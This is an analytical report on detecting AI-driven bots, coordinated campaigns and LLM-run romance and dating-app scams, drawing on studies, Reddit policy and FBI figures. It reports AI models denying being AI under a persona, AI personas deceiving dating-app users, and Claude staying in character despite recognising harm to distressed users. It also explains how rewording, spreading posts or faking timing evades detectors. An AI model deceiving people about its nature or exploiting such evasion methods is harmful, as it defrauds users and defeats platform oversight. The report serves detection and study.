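However, each of these models was trained on just one task before being tested on another. Centaur, which was trained on many experiments, passed 44% of the time without specific training on these three tasks. Because the tasks are well known, its training data may have included versions of them. Nobody has yet shown how a model trained on hundreds of tasks would do on an entirely new one.

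A website that used the same 30 tasks every day would give attackers time to train on all of them. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically, but the site would then have to collect new human results for each task to establish how humans perform it. If it recruited participants online, it would first have to verify that they were human.

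## Automated accounts on Reddit and other social platforms

A social platform can follow an account for months, whereas a survey researcher sees each respondent for only a few minutes. That history was good evidence of whether an account was a bot when bots posted on a timer and repeated themselves. Bots can now use language models to avoid repetition, and varying the timing was never difficult. Activity patterns still seem to expose careless bots, but they may reveal almost nothing about well-disguised ones. Reddit now asks suspicious accounts to prove there is a person behind them, but it still relies largely on behaviour to decide which accounts to ask.

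### What an account's history reveals

The simplest sign of a bot is its posting rate, since few people post 500 times a day. The daily rhythm also helps, because most accounts go quiet for several hours at about the same time each day while their owners sleep. Simple bots often reuse text from a template. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that bots also tend to form dense clusters in their networks of contacts and to have few mutual connections.

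Researchers can also write an account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply. A bot that only reposts produces RRRRRRRR, which compresses much more than a person's varied string.

Platforms combine these signals with technical evidence. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026), written by a former moderator of small Reddit communities, describes how in 2021 Reddit accidentally revealed its spam filter's notes on removed comments. The notes listed the commenter's account age, karma (a score based on other users' votes), number of reports against the account, network provider, email provider and browser.

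Burstiness is a more precise measure of timing. It compares the variation in the gaps between posts with their average length:

B = (s − m) / (s + m)

Here m is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account that posts exactly once an hour has no variation, so s is 0 and B is −1. If posts come at random times but at a steady average rate, s equals m and B is 0. People usually score above 0 because they post in bursts. Suppose someone repeatedly posts ten times in quick succession and then stays away for ten hours. Nine of every ten gaps are close to zero and one is 600 minutes, so the mean is 60 minutes, the standard deviation is 180 minutes and B is 0.5. This person's burstiness is very different from the hourly bot's, even though both post 24 times a day.

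The measure, B, needs a fairly long history. With n gaps, B can't be higher than (√(n−1) − 1) / (√(n−1) + 1), which is only 0.33 for five gaps. An operator who replaces accounts every few days may never give a detector enough data.

Burstiness is also easy to fake, even without AI. A bot whose gaps between posts are spread evenly between 30 and 90 minutes scores about −0.55, and one that copied its gaps from a person's history would score the same as that person. It used to be harder to give the bot something to say at those times. A language model can write a relevant reply to whatever other users are discussing, so the account can time its posts to follow the conversation as a person would, and it never has to repeat a sentence.

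Some people post like bots. In *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, Graham and Carlon (2026) studied Reddit users who repeatedly posted the mushroom emoji to show they belonged to a group. They call repetitive posting "botting" whether a person or a program does it, because repetition alone doesn't show which it was. People who work nights or schedule posts for a business might also look suspicious because of when they post.

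### Older detectors and newer bots

Wang, Lin and colleagues compared their detector, TRACE-Bot, with older ones on two collections of human and bot accounts, in which language models wrote the bots' posts. Fox8-23 contains 1,140 human accounts and 1,140 bots that were active on Twitter. BotSim-24 contains 1,000 human accounts and 1,906 bots from BotSim, a simulation in which language models post, reply and form connections over many rounds.

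The table shows the accuracy of TRACE-Bot and six of the older detectors. The full results imply that about half the accounts in each test were bots, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | Main evidence | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | Order of actions, as a string of letters | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| Arin and Kutlu's | Sequence of activity | 96.3% | 81.5% |
| Mou and Lee's | Hand-picked and learned features | 96.2% | 63.0% |
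| SEBot | Network of contacts | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| LMBot | Text and network | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| CACL | Network of contacts | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, activity and text | 98.5% | 97.5% |

The researchers tested 13 older detectors, counting three versions of one separately. Twelve were less accurate on BotSim-24 than on the other collection, nine of them by more than ten percentage points. A detector that works on one set of AI-driven bots may therefore fail on another. Because both collections contain AI-driven bots, the results don't measure how much accuracy detectors lose when AI-driven bots replace traditional ones. On that question, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) cites the original BotSim study, which found that detectors trained on traditional bots were less accurate on its simulated ones.

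Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested each kind of evidence separately.

| Evidence given to TRACE-Bot | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text of posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |

Activity was still useful for detecting the Twitter bots in Fox8-23, where a person was about 5.2 times as likely as a bot to have activity that the detector accepted as human. On BotSim-24 this likelihood ratio was only about 1.2, so activity was almost no help in telling people from bots.

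However, BotSim's designers decided how their bots would behave. The result shows that software can produce activity that this detector can't distinguish from a person's, but it doesn't show how many real operators run bots like that.

The near-perfect scores for profiles are suspicious. In BotSim-24, the people have real profiles and the bots' profiles are simulated, so the detector may have learned to recognise the simulation. Fox8-23 has a similar problem. Its human accounts were collected in about 2017 to 2019 and its bots in 2023, and the profile data include each account's creation date. A detector could do well just by labelling newer accounts as bots.

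Results elsewhere vary just as widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 215 papers from 2019 to 2024. Some reported detection accuracy above 98%, while others found that up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection.

### Looking for groups instead of single accounts

An account can look perfectly ordinary until someone compares it with others. If ten accounts that seem unconnected keep making the same unusual claim within minutes of each other, one operator may be running all of them. Researchers therefore began to look for coordination, which also works when people run some of the accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe a typical method:

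1. Choose something that independent accounts rarely share, such as an identical sentence posted within the same hour.
2. Compare every pair of accounts, i and j, and count their matching posts, cᵢⱼ.
3. Adjust for how much each account posts, using wᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / √(nᵢnⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of original posts.
4. Add up each account's five strongest ties to get its score.
5. Examine the accounts with the highest scores.

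The adjustment in step 3 matters because busy news accounts cover the same events and so publish many similar posts. Suppose two news channels publish 2,000 posts each and 100 of them match, which gives a tie of 0.05. Two channels in a campaign publish 196 posts each and 56 match, which gives a tie of 0.29. The campaign channels have a stronger tie despite having fewer matches, because the matches make up a much larger part of their output.

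In October 2026, Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how well this works when a language model writes the posts. They collected 1.07 million messages about the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran from 195 public Telegram channels. They then added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign channel mixed ordinary posts in the style of a real channel with posts that promoted a fictional claim. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

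Three common detectors failed as soon as the campaign stopped showing the one sign each was looking for.

| What the detector looks for | AUC when the sign is present | What removes the sign | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Rewording each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at almost the same time | 0.95–0.97 | Spreading posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Identical links | 1.00 | Leaving out the links | No better than guessing |

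An operator with a language model can make these changes with almost no effort. A detector that looked for similar wording did better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on most reworded campaigns, but the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the fictional claim contained no distinctive names.

The best detector compared the meaning of posts, using a model that turns each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. The detector separated campaign channels from real ones almost perfectly (AUC 1.00), as long as each channel posted about the claim four times a day. Rewording the posts, translating them or staggering their timing made no difference.

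Posting less often made the campaign channels harder to find. When each channel promoted a vague claim only once a day, the AUC was still 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 when each channel wrote in its own voice. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

A campaign whose channels rarely post about its claim gets scores much like those of the more repetitive real channels. A channel that posts about the claim four times among 14 posts a day scores about 5 × 4/14, or 1.4, if each of those four posts matches one from at least five other channels. With one such post among 11, the score is about 0.45. The median score among real channels in one week was 0.14, but a tenth of them scored 0.44 or more.

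Catching quiet campaigns therefore means flagging many real channels. To find 80% of the channels in the campaign that used separate voices, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels and up to 195 real ones, it would produce about 32 false positives for eight correct detections. The detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 29% of those collecting open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector based on wording had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

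### What simulations get wrong

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built TeleTwin, a simulated version of Telegram in which one language model played 100 of the channels. When they added campaigns to it, every detector failed. The AUC of the detector that compared meanings dropped to about 0.6, even for a kind of campaign it had detected perfectly in the real data.

Campaign channels in the simulation were harder to detect partly because they published more ordinary posts, but the researchers think the main reason was the simulated channels around them. Those channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style, which made the whole simulated platform look like a coordinated campaign to the detector. Their median similarity score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for real channels.

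Results from simulations such as BotSim therefore need checking against real accounts. TeleTwin may also show what real platforms will become. If more people use language models to write their posts, unconnected accounts will sound more alike and real campaigns will be harder to detect.

Successful campaigns could make this worse. Some of the simulated channels that saw the campaign's claim repeated it in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as part of the campaign. A detector that compares only content can't easily tell people who spread a claim for an operator from people who believe it.

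The real-data test is limited too, because the campaign channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use old accounts. It also used Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers, so the results may not carry over directly to Reddit, where people mostly reply to each other.

### The Zurich experiment

In 2025, Reddit users learned that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers had not told users that AI wrote them. According to IBTimes UK's *Face ID on Reddit?* (2026), the AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and received over 10,000 upvotes.

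Social Media Today noted that the AI was reportedly more persuasive than people. The comparison may have been unfair, because the researchers' instructions to the model suggested sharing personal stories, which, as software developer Willison (2025) pointed out, the model had to invent. The result might show only that arguments are more persuasive when the writer is free to make up experiences.

The experiment is better evidence that undisclosed AI comments can attract ordinary approval in a community devoted to careful argument. Each comment responded to what a user had posted, so the researchers did not need to repeat a slogan or promote a single claim, the patterns that coordination detectors look for.

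Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, responded that the company would need to know whether its users were human, but not their names. Reddit published its detailed plan almost a year later.

The relaunched version of Digg, a rival to Reddit where users share and vote on links, closed in March 2026. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* attributes the closure to bot-driven spam. The closure was a warning for Reddit because both sites rank posts by users' votes, so bots that vote can determine what everyone else sees.

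### Reddit's policy of March 2026

On March 25, 2026, Huffman published a policy under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". It has four parts, which PPC Land (2026) describes in detail:

- Permitted bots, such as tools that help moderators, carry an "App" label.
- Reddit continues to remove spam accounts and harmful bots, at an average of 100,000 accounts a day.
- Reddit may ask an account that seems automated to confirm that a person is behind it.
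- Users get easier ways to report suspected bots, and Reddit plans to take account of comments that accuse another user of being one.

Reddit's labels for automated accounts began to appear on profiles on March 31, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Users are supposed to assume that any account without a label belongs to a person. This works for bots that developers register or Reddit identifies, but it could make people more likely to trust bots that remain unlabelled.

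PPC Land corrected its article to say that the figure of 100,000 removals a day describes a long-standing operation, not a new crackdown. Outsiders can't use the figure to calculate recall, the share of bots Reddit catches, because they don't know how many bots remain. An operator who loses an account can often open another, so a few operators could be responsible for many of the removals.

Reddit intends the human check to be rare. For now the check uses passkeys and Face ID, and Reddit is considering World ID, a service that uses biometrics to show that someone is a unique person. Reddit will use government identity documents only where the law requires them. It may restrict accounts that fail the check. According to Biometric Update, Huffman acknowledged that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something".

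Reddit's policy doesn't ban AI-written posts, although individual communities can. The company wants a person behind each account, but that person may use a language model to write every comment, so readers still can't tell whether a comment expresses anyone's own opinion.

### Results and complaints

On July 6, 2026, Reddit reported that its automated systems were catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, preventing 23 million views of spam and cancelling nearly two million fake votes. The company said it examined signals from the moment someone created an account, and used language models to find "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behaviour" (quoted in The Star, *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, 2026). Like the researchers, Reddit is looking for groups as well as single accounts.

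Reddit users' exposure to spam fell by 20%. The Star says this was compared with the same period a year earlier, but Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) says it was compared with the previous three months. Engadget also reports a fall of more than 40% in users' exposure to harmful content, while Social Media Today describes that figure as a fall in false positives. Even if Social Media Today is right, we can't tell from a percentage fall how many people Reddit still wrongly flags.

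These results can't show whether the March policy worked, because the 20% fall and the 25,000 daily catches are for January to March, and Huffman announced the policy only six days before that period ended. The reports also omit how many accounts Reddit has asked to verify and how many passed.

Volunteer moderators still made more than 52% of Reddit's post and comment removals in the second half of 2025. Their job became harder that year when Reddit began letting users hide their posting history, because volunteers can't check hidden posts for repetition. Reddit's own systems can still access those posts. Moderators told Reddit that bot farms were using hidden histories to avoid detection, according to PPC Land.

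Chatbots often quote Reddit, which gives marketers a growing reason to plant posts there. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) summarises a report that marketing firms were using AI agents to flood the site, especially r/biohackers, a community about health and self-improvement. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company helps brands get chatbots to mention them, told Bloomberg that Reddit had removed some of the company's posts. Ahmed responded by continuing to post new material so that chatbots would always have something to quote.

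Promoting a planted post costs little. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of an upvote at $0.02 and estimates that about 40 cents' worth is enough to lift a post into the range that chatbots quote.

When Reddit announced the policy, users complained mostly about false positives and privacy. PPC Land describes one user who had lost her Instagram account after Instagram mistook her for a bot. She sent video recordings of herself but could not get the account back. Others feared that users would report people they disagreed with as bots. Several said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory.

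### Who gets asked

Reddit decides which accounts must verify that they are human partly from their behaviour. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the triggers include how quickly an account tries to write or post. An account that posts at an ordinary pace, varies its text and attracts no complaints may never be asked to verify.

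The share of bots that the check stops is:

P(Reddit flags the bot) × P(the bot fails the check, if flagged)

Suppose Reddit flags 90% of clumsy bots but only 5% of well-disguised ones, and only flagged accounts have to take a check to show they are human. Even if no bot can pass the check, it stops only 5% of the disguised bots. A stronger check wouldn't help, because the other 95% never have to take it.

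The check makes false positives less harmful, because a person whom Reddit wrongly suspects can respond with a fingerprint or face scan instead of losing the account. Reddit could therefore flag accounts on weaker evidence. But it had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, so wrongly flagging even 0.1% of them would affect about 121,000 people, some of whom would be unable or unwilling to pass the check.

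Reddit could estimate how many bots it misses by asking a small random sample of ordinary-looking accounts to prove that a human runs them. Refusals would complicate the estimate, since they would come from people who care about privacy as well as from bots. Reddit's policy doesn't provide for such a sample, because it asks for proof only from accounts that already seem suspicious.

An account that Reddit flags can still pass the check if its operator is available to respond. A passkey doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person, so one marketer could confirm several accounts and then let a language model keep writing for all of them, as the Zurich researchers could have done.

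## Romance scams run by language models

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges exchange text messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes. The judges knew that one partner was a program, and afterwards had to say which was the person. When the researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. The analysis covered 1,023 games with GPT-4.5 and three other programs, played by 284 students and Prolific workers.

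The character was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The last column below is the judge's chance of picking the person divided by the chance of picking the program.

| Program | Picked as the human | Likelihood ratio of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing the character | 56% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 1.6 |
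| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 1.8 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 3.8 |

When GPT-4.5 played a character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so a partner they picked as the human was more likely to be the program. The judges had to choose between two partners, and some may have found both convincing, or neither, so the 73% doesn't measure how many people GPT-4.5 would fool on its own.

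Judges made small talk in 61% of the games. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences helped least, and courtship consists largely of that kind of talk.

Unlike the judges in a five-minute Turing test, the victim of a romance scam gets no warning that they may be talking to a program, has no real person alongside for comparison, and usually wants the conversation to go well. But a scam lasts for weeks, which gives a program far more chances to forget or contradict something, and it succeeds only if the victim sends money. The test can't show whether a model could stay consistent for that long and persuade someone to send money.

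### Hook, line and sinker

In romance-baiting, scammers build emotional trust with a victim over weeks, then steer them to a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 to find out how much of the scam AI could take over. Most of the insiders had worked in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the 145, 115 were low-level workers, mainly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were more senior people, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

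The researchers divide the scam into three stages:

- Hook: workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
- Line: over weeks or months, workers send the remaining targets frequent, personal messages until they trust the sender.
- Sinker: senior staff take over and persuade the target to invest through a fake website, which shows invented profits and later blocks withdrawals.

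In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% (roughly 260 people) worked on the first two stages. This figure comes from a single organisation, and it counts the people assigned to those stages, not the share of their work that a model could do. Some of that work, such as the occasional video call, is not text. The study's summary therefore goes too far when it applies the figure to scam labour in general and describes the work as ready for automation.

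All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to answer several targets at once. But no insider reported that AI had taken over the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a commercial model.

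Other evidence is also consistent with people working with AI. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently based in Cambodia, that were used to translate and write messages for a romance and investment scam. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies global security, examined software that scam compounds use. One product manages conversations on 15 platforms and can reply automatically. Another translates more than 100 languages, and a third uses AI to monitor the workers.

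The Associated Press's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes one of those workers, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. Posing as a Singaporean woman, Koorimannil chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Even a 12-hour shift would have left only about seven minutes for each of them. Even when a person was typing, then, the compounds could send weeks of attentive messages without giving any recipient much time, although such messages once suggested that the sender had.

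### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues next tested whether an AI agent could build trust itself. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the lead author's university who had received six hours of training. The other was an agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that gave it a memory of earlier chats and imitated the timing and mistakes of human texting. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, but kept the conversation platonic. The 22 volunteers who finished did not know that one partner was an AI.

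At the end, the volunteers filled in questionnaires about each partner and reported trusting the AI more overall (p = 0.007). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in 1,000. The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and less clear for reliability (p = 0.076). Most volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI.

The p-value accounts for chance differences between volunteers, but not for the choice of human partners. The partners were university staff who chatted with volunteers as part of their normal work, and more talented or more motivated people might have earned more trust. Real scammers have months of practice, and their supervisors may beat them if they fail.

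On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the person. With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 27–65% for the AI and 7–39% for the person.

Because every volunteer received both requests, the fairest test looks only at those who agreed to one and not the other. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but they don't report how many volunteers agreed to both, so the strength of the evidence could lie anywhere between two extremes:

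| Volunteers who installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the person's app | Chance of so uneven a split if the partners were equally persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 18% |

The first figure is the chance that six coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁶. The result is significant at the usual 5% level in the first case but not in the second.

The AI and the person also recommended different apps on different pretexts. The AI recommended a productivity app, which it had mentioned two days earlier as something it was helping a friend improve, while the person recommended a puzzle app. Some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave volunteers a reason to trust them that a scammer's target wouldn't have. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for lack of time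 or interest according to the researchers. A scammer would have lost those people too, and counting them as refusals lowers the rates to 31% and 13%.

The trial is therefore good evidence that an AI agent can keep up a friendship for a week with people who aren't expecting an AI, probably at least as well as lightly trained staff can, but it doesn't show that 46% of targets would hand over their savings. The researchers list the short duration as a limitation because real scams can last for months. A week can be realistic, though, since Koorimannil's supervisors allowed four days to make each target fall in love.

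### Clues that nobody was looking for

After the trial, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which one, and 20 of the 22 answered correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight bias could explain the volunteers' confidence but not their accuracy, so the conversations must have contained real clues. The volunteers had either noticed these clues and explained them away, or recognised them only once they had a reason to look.

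Some volunteers became suspicious during the week, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of them later dropped their suspicions. When the agent forgot volunteers' names or introduced itself twice, a casual apology was enough to reassure them.

The volunteers may have been reasoning sensibly. The 20 correct answers and two wrong ones suggest that, for someone comparing the two partners, the clues favoured the right answer by about ten to one. Suppose a dating-app user thinks there is a 1% chance that a match is a program. Evidence of that strength would raise the chance only to about 9%, so the user would still reasonably conclude that the match was probably human. In this trial, conversation still helped people identify the AI if they knew that one partner was an AI, but not if they thought the possibility too remote to consider.

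Asking the partner directly whether they were an AI didn't help. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then put five versions of the question to each model, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers contained an admission of being an AI. A person would also deny it, so a denial is equally likely from a human or a model (a likelihood ratio of 1).

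### Why the filters found nothing

AI companies offer filters that developers can use to check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days. For ethical reasons, they generated the conversations with GPT-4.1 instead of using real victims' chats. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it triggered the filter.

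| Conversations | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The study reports that the filters detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting conversations, because every flag was for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI's tool flagged some affectionate teasing as harassment.

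Llama Guard's results show why romance-baiting is harder to catch than other scams. A fake tax collector threatens the target and demands money, so individual messages reveal the scam. In the first two stages of romance-baiting, the scammer asks how the target slept or sympathises about a bad day at work. A friend is just as likely to send such messages, so even a thousand of them are not evidence of a scam. The harm comes from the sender's false identity and the later request for money, which probably comes from somebody else. The test conversations ended before that request.

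The other two filters are a weaker test of the idea because they look mainly for abusive language and missed every tax and shopping scam as well. Their failure is little evidence of how a filter built to find fraud would perform.

The flags from OpenAI's tool may also be more informative than the researchers suggest. The tool flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations but only one of the 250 ordinary chats. A flag can be useful evidence even if the stated reason is wrong. But the ordinary chats may have been shorter or less flirtatious, in which case the tool would probably flag many real couples too.

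It might be better to follow a whole conversation and look for unusually fast intimacy followed by talk of money. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, built a chatbot that does this for the messaging service LINE. It uses a language model to match a conversation to one of seven stages that social scientists have identified in romance scams, then explains the stage and gives advice. Because this method relies on where the conversation is heading, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program is writing. But the tool can only help people who choose to use it, and a target who trusts the scammer may see no need.

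### Dating apps filled with AI personas

CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes a case Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which AI had taken over most of the conversation. A studio in China ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for users in the United States. The apps claimed all their members were real, but about three in four profiles were AI personas run by Claude.

In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case. That is almost 170,000 messages a day. To send as many by hand, the studio would have needed about 230 people, each writing one message a minute for 12 hours every day.

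The studio also hired real people, who stepped in when a user asked for a video call, a photo or a link to a social media account. A video call therefore proved that a person existed, but not that this person had written the earlier messages. Even the hired people mostly chose from three AI-written replies that the software offered them. The studio told Claude not to admit to being a bot, and its system flagged users who became suspicious.

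Users paid the studio for credits to keep chatting, so unlike romance-baiting, the scheme didn't need someone skilled at persuading people to invest. That probably made it easier to automate than the scams run from compounds. According to the report, nobody outside Anthropic has verified the findings, and the users' total losses are unknown.

In a few of the conversations Anthropic examined, users said they were seriously ill or in great distress. Claude recognised in its internal reasoning that continuing could harm them, but it stayed in character.

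Newer models may be harder to misuse in this way. Anthropic (2026) says that only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and that case concerned the illicit copying of a model's abilities. The dating apps may have avoided those models because the models refused or because they cost more. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested models in a simulated online environment and found that the leading models' safeguards withstood attempts to run a romance scam.

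*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that models gave only limited practical help to a user seeking information for romance scams and other frauds, at least without advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. This is fairly reassuring, but scam compounds already have detailed playbooks. They use models mostly for labour, such as translating a warm message or replying kindly to a lonely person, and such requests contain little that would trigger a refusal.

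A company that hosts a model can see all of a customer's traffic, so it can notice patterns that a filter reading single messages would miss. Thousands of personas on a few related accounts look suspicious even if every chat is friendly, much as a coordinated campaign on a social platform is easier to spot than any one of its accounts. The company can't see this traffic if scammers download a model and run it on their own computers.

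### What cheaper conversation changes

A scammer has a reason to keep courting a target only if:

p × L > c

A target is worth pursuing if the amount the scammer would get, multiplied by the chance that the target eventually pays, at least covers the cost of the courtship. According to ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, US regulators received over 70,000 reports of romance scams in 2025, with losses of $1.47 billion, or about $21,000 per report. Suppose that the scammer would get $20,000 and that the courtship costs $100 in labour, an invented figure. The target is then worth pursuing if the chance of success is at least 1 in 200. If AI cuts the cost by 90%, to $10, a chance of 1 in 2,000 is enough.

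The compounds now drop poor and sceptical people early because courting them would waste labour. If conversation were cheaper, many of those people would be worth pursuing, and smaller scams could also become profitable. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether models will run a delivery-fee scam on an online marketplace, points out that every conversation still costs an AI scammer money, even when the target never sends any. A scam with a small payoff therefore needs very cheap text or a good way of choosing targets.

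In a simulation, Francis, Bright and Gallacher found that medium-sized open models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. This is the best current estimate of the saving, though simulated targets may be easier to deceive than real ones. Very small models weren't capable enough to run a scam on their own. The insiders said that trafficked workers were cheaper than AI, but they were talking about commercial models in 2024 and 2025. A medium-sized open model in late 2026 is much cheaper and lacks the safeguards that stopped the leading models.

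Automating the conversations also wouldn't remove a scam's other costs. If the division in Myanmar replaced all 260 of its chat workers, it would still need the other 40 people, who close the deals, launder the money and run the websites. Insiders of every rank said the final stage goes to senior specialists, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. If AI brought in ten times as many trusting targets, the number of these specialists would limit how many the division could defraud.

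Criminals disagree about how much AI helps. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, concludes that some AI tools may be useful for fraud but will not necessarily transform it. Automated chat still needed a lot of human review, and some forum members argued that the market was so saturated that contact with a real person had become more valuable.

### Scammers who really are human

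A trafficked worker in a compound passes every test of being human, including solving a CAPTCHA, typing with a human rhythm and unlocking a passkey with a fingerprint. Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could expose an AI by asking a partner to do something people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial tasks, but a worker would pass that test too. A video call is little better because, according to insiders, compounds routinely used face-swapping software to match the caller's face to the profile photos.

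Such tests protect only against scams that have no person available to take them, and the dating-app studio had people on call to do this.

People are also paid to chat outside the compounds. ICIJ investigated dating platforms whose marketing partners employ "chat operators" to build up the profiles of human models and translate their love notes in real time. The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates. A user of such a site may be messaging a real person but be wrong about who is writing and why.

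AI has not replaced all the workers in scam compounds so far. The Associated Press reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025, which suggests that the gangs still expect to need many human workers.

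## The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

If AI makes scams cheaper to run, official statistics should show more of them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, contains the bureau's first count of complaints that mention AI. IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the American public reports online crime. The count is very weak evidence that AI caused the fast rise in reported losses, though some victims do report AI.

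### What the FBI counted

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Losses came to $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million.

| | Total | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| All losses | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
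| Losses to business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Losses to romance and similar scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Losses of people aged 60 or over | $7,748m | $352m | 4.5% |

(In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier, often from a hacked email account, and gets a payment sent to the wrong place.)

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This difference doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative, because 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, by far the most costly common crime in the data. Among investment complaints alone, the gap is much smaller, with an average loss of about $145,000 for those with the AI label and $118,500 overall.

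People aged 60 or over filed 201,266 complaints, 37% more than in 2024, and their losses rose by 59%. They filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the AI-related losses, an average of $112,000 per complaint. AI came up in 1.6% of their complaints and 2.4% of everyone else's. Criminals may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to notice or mention it.

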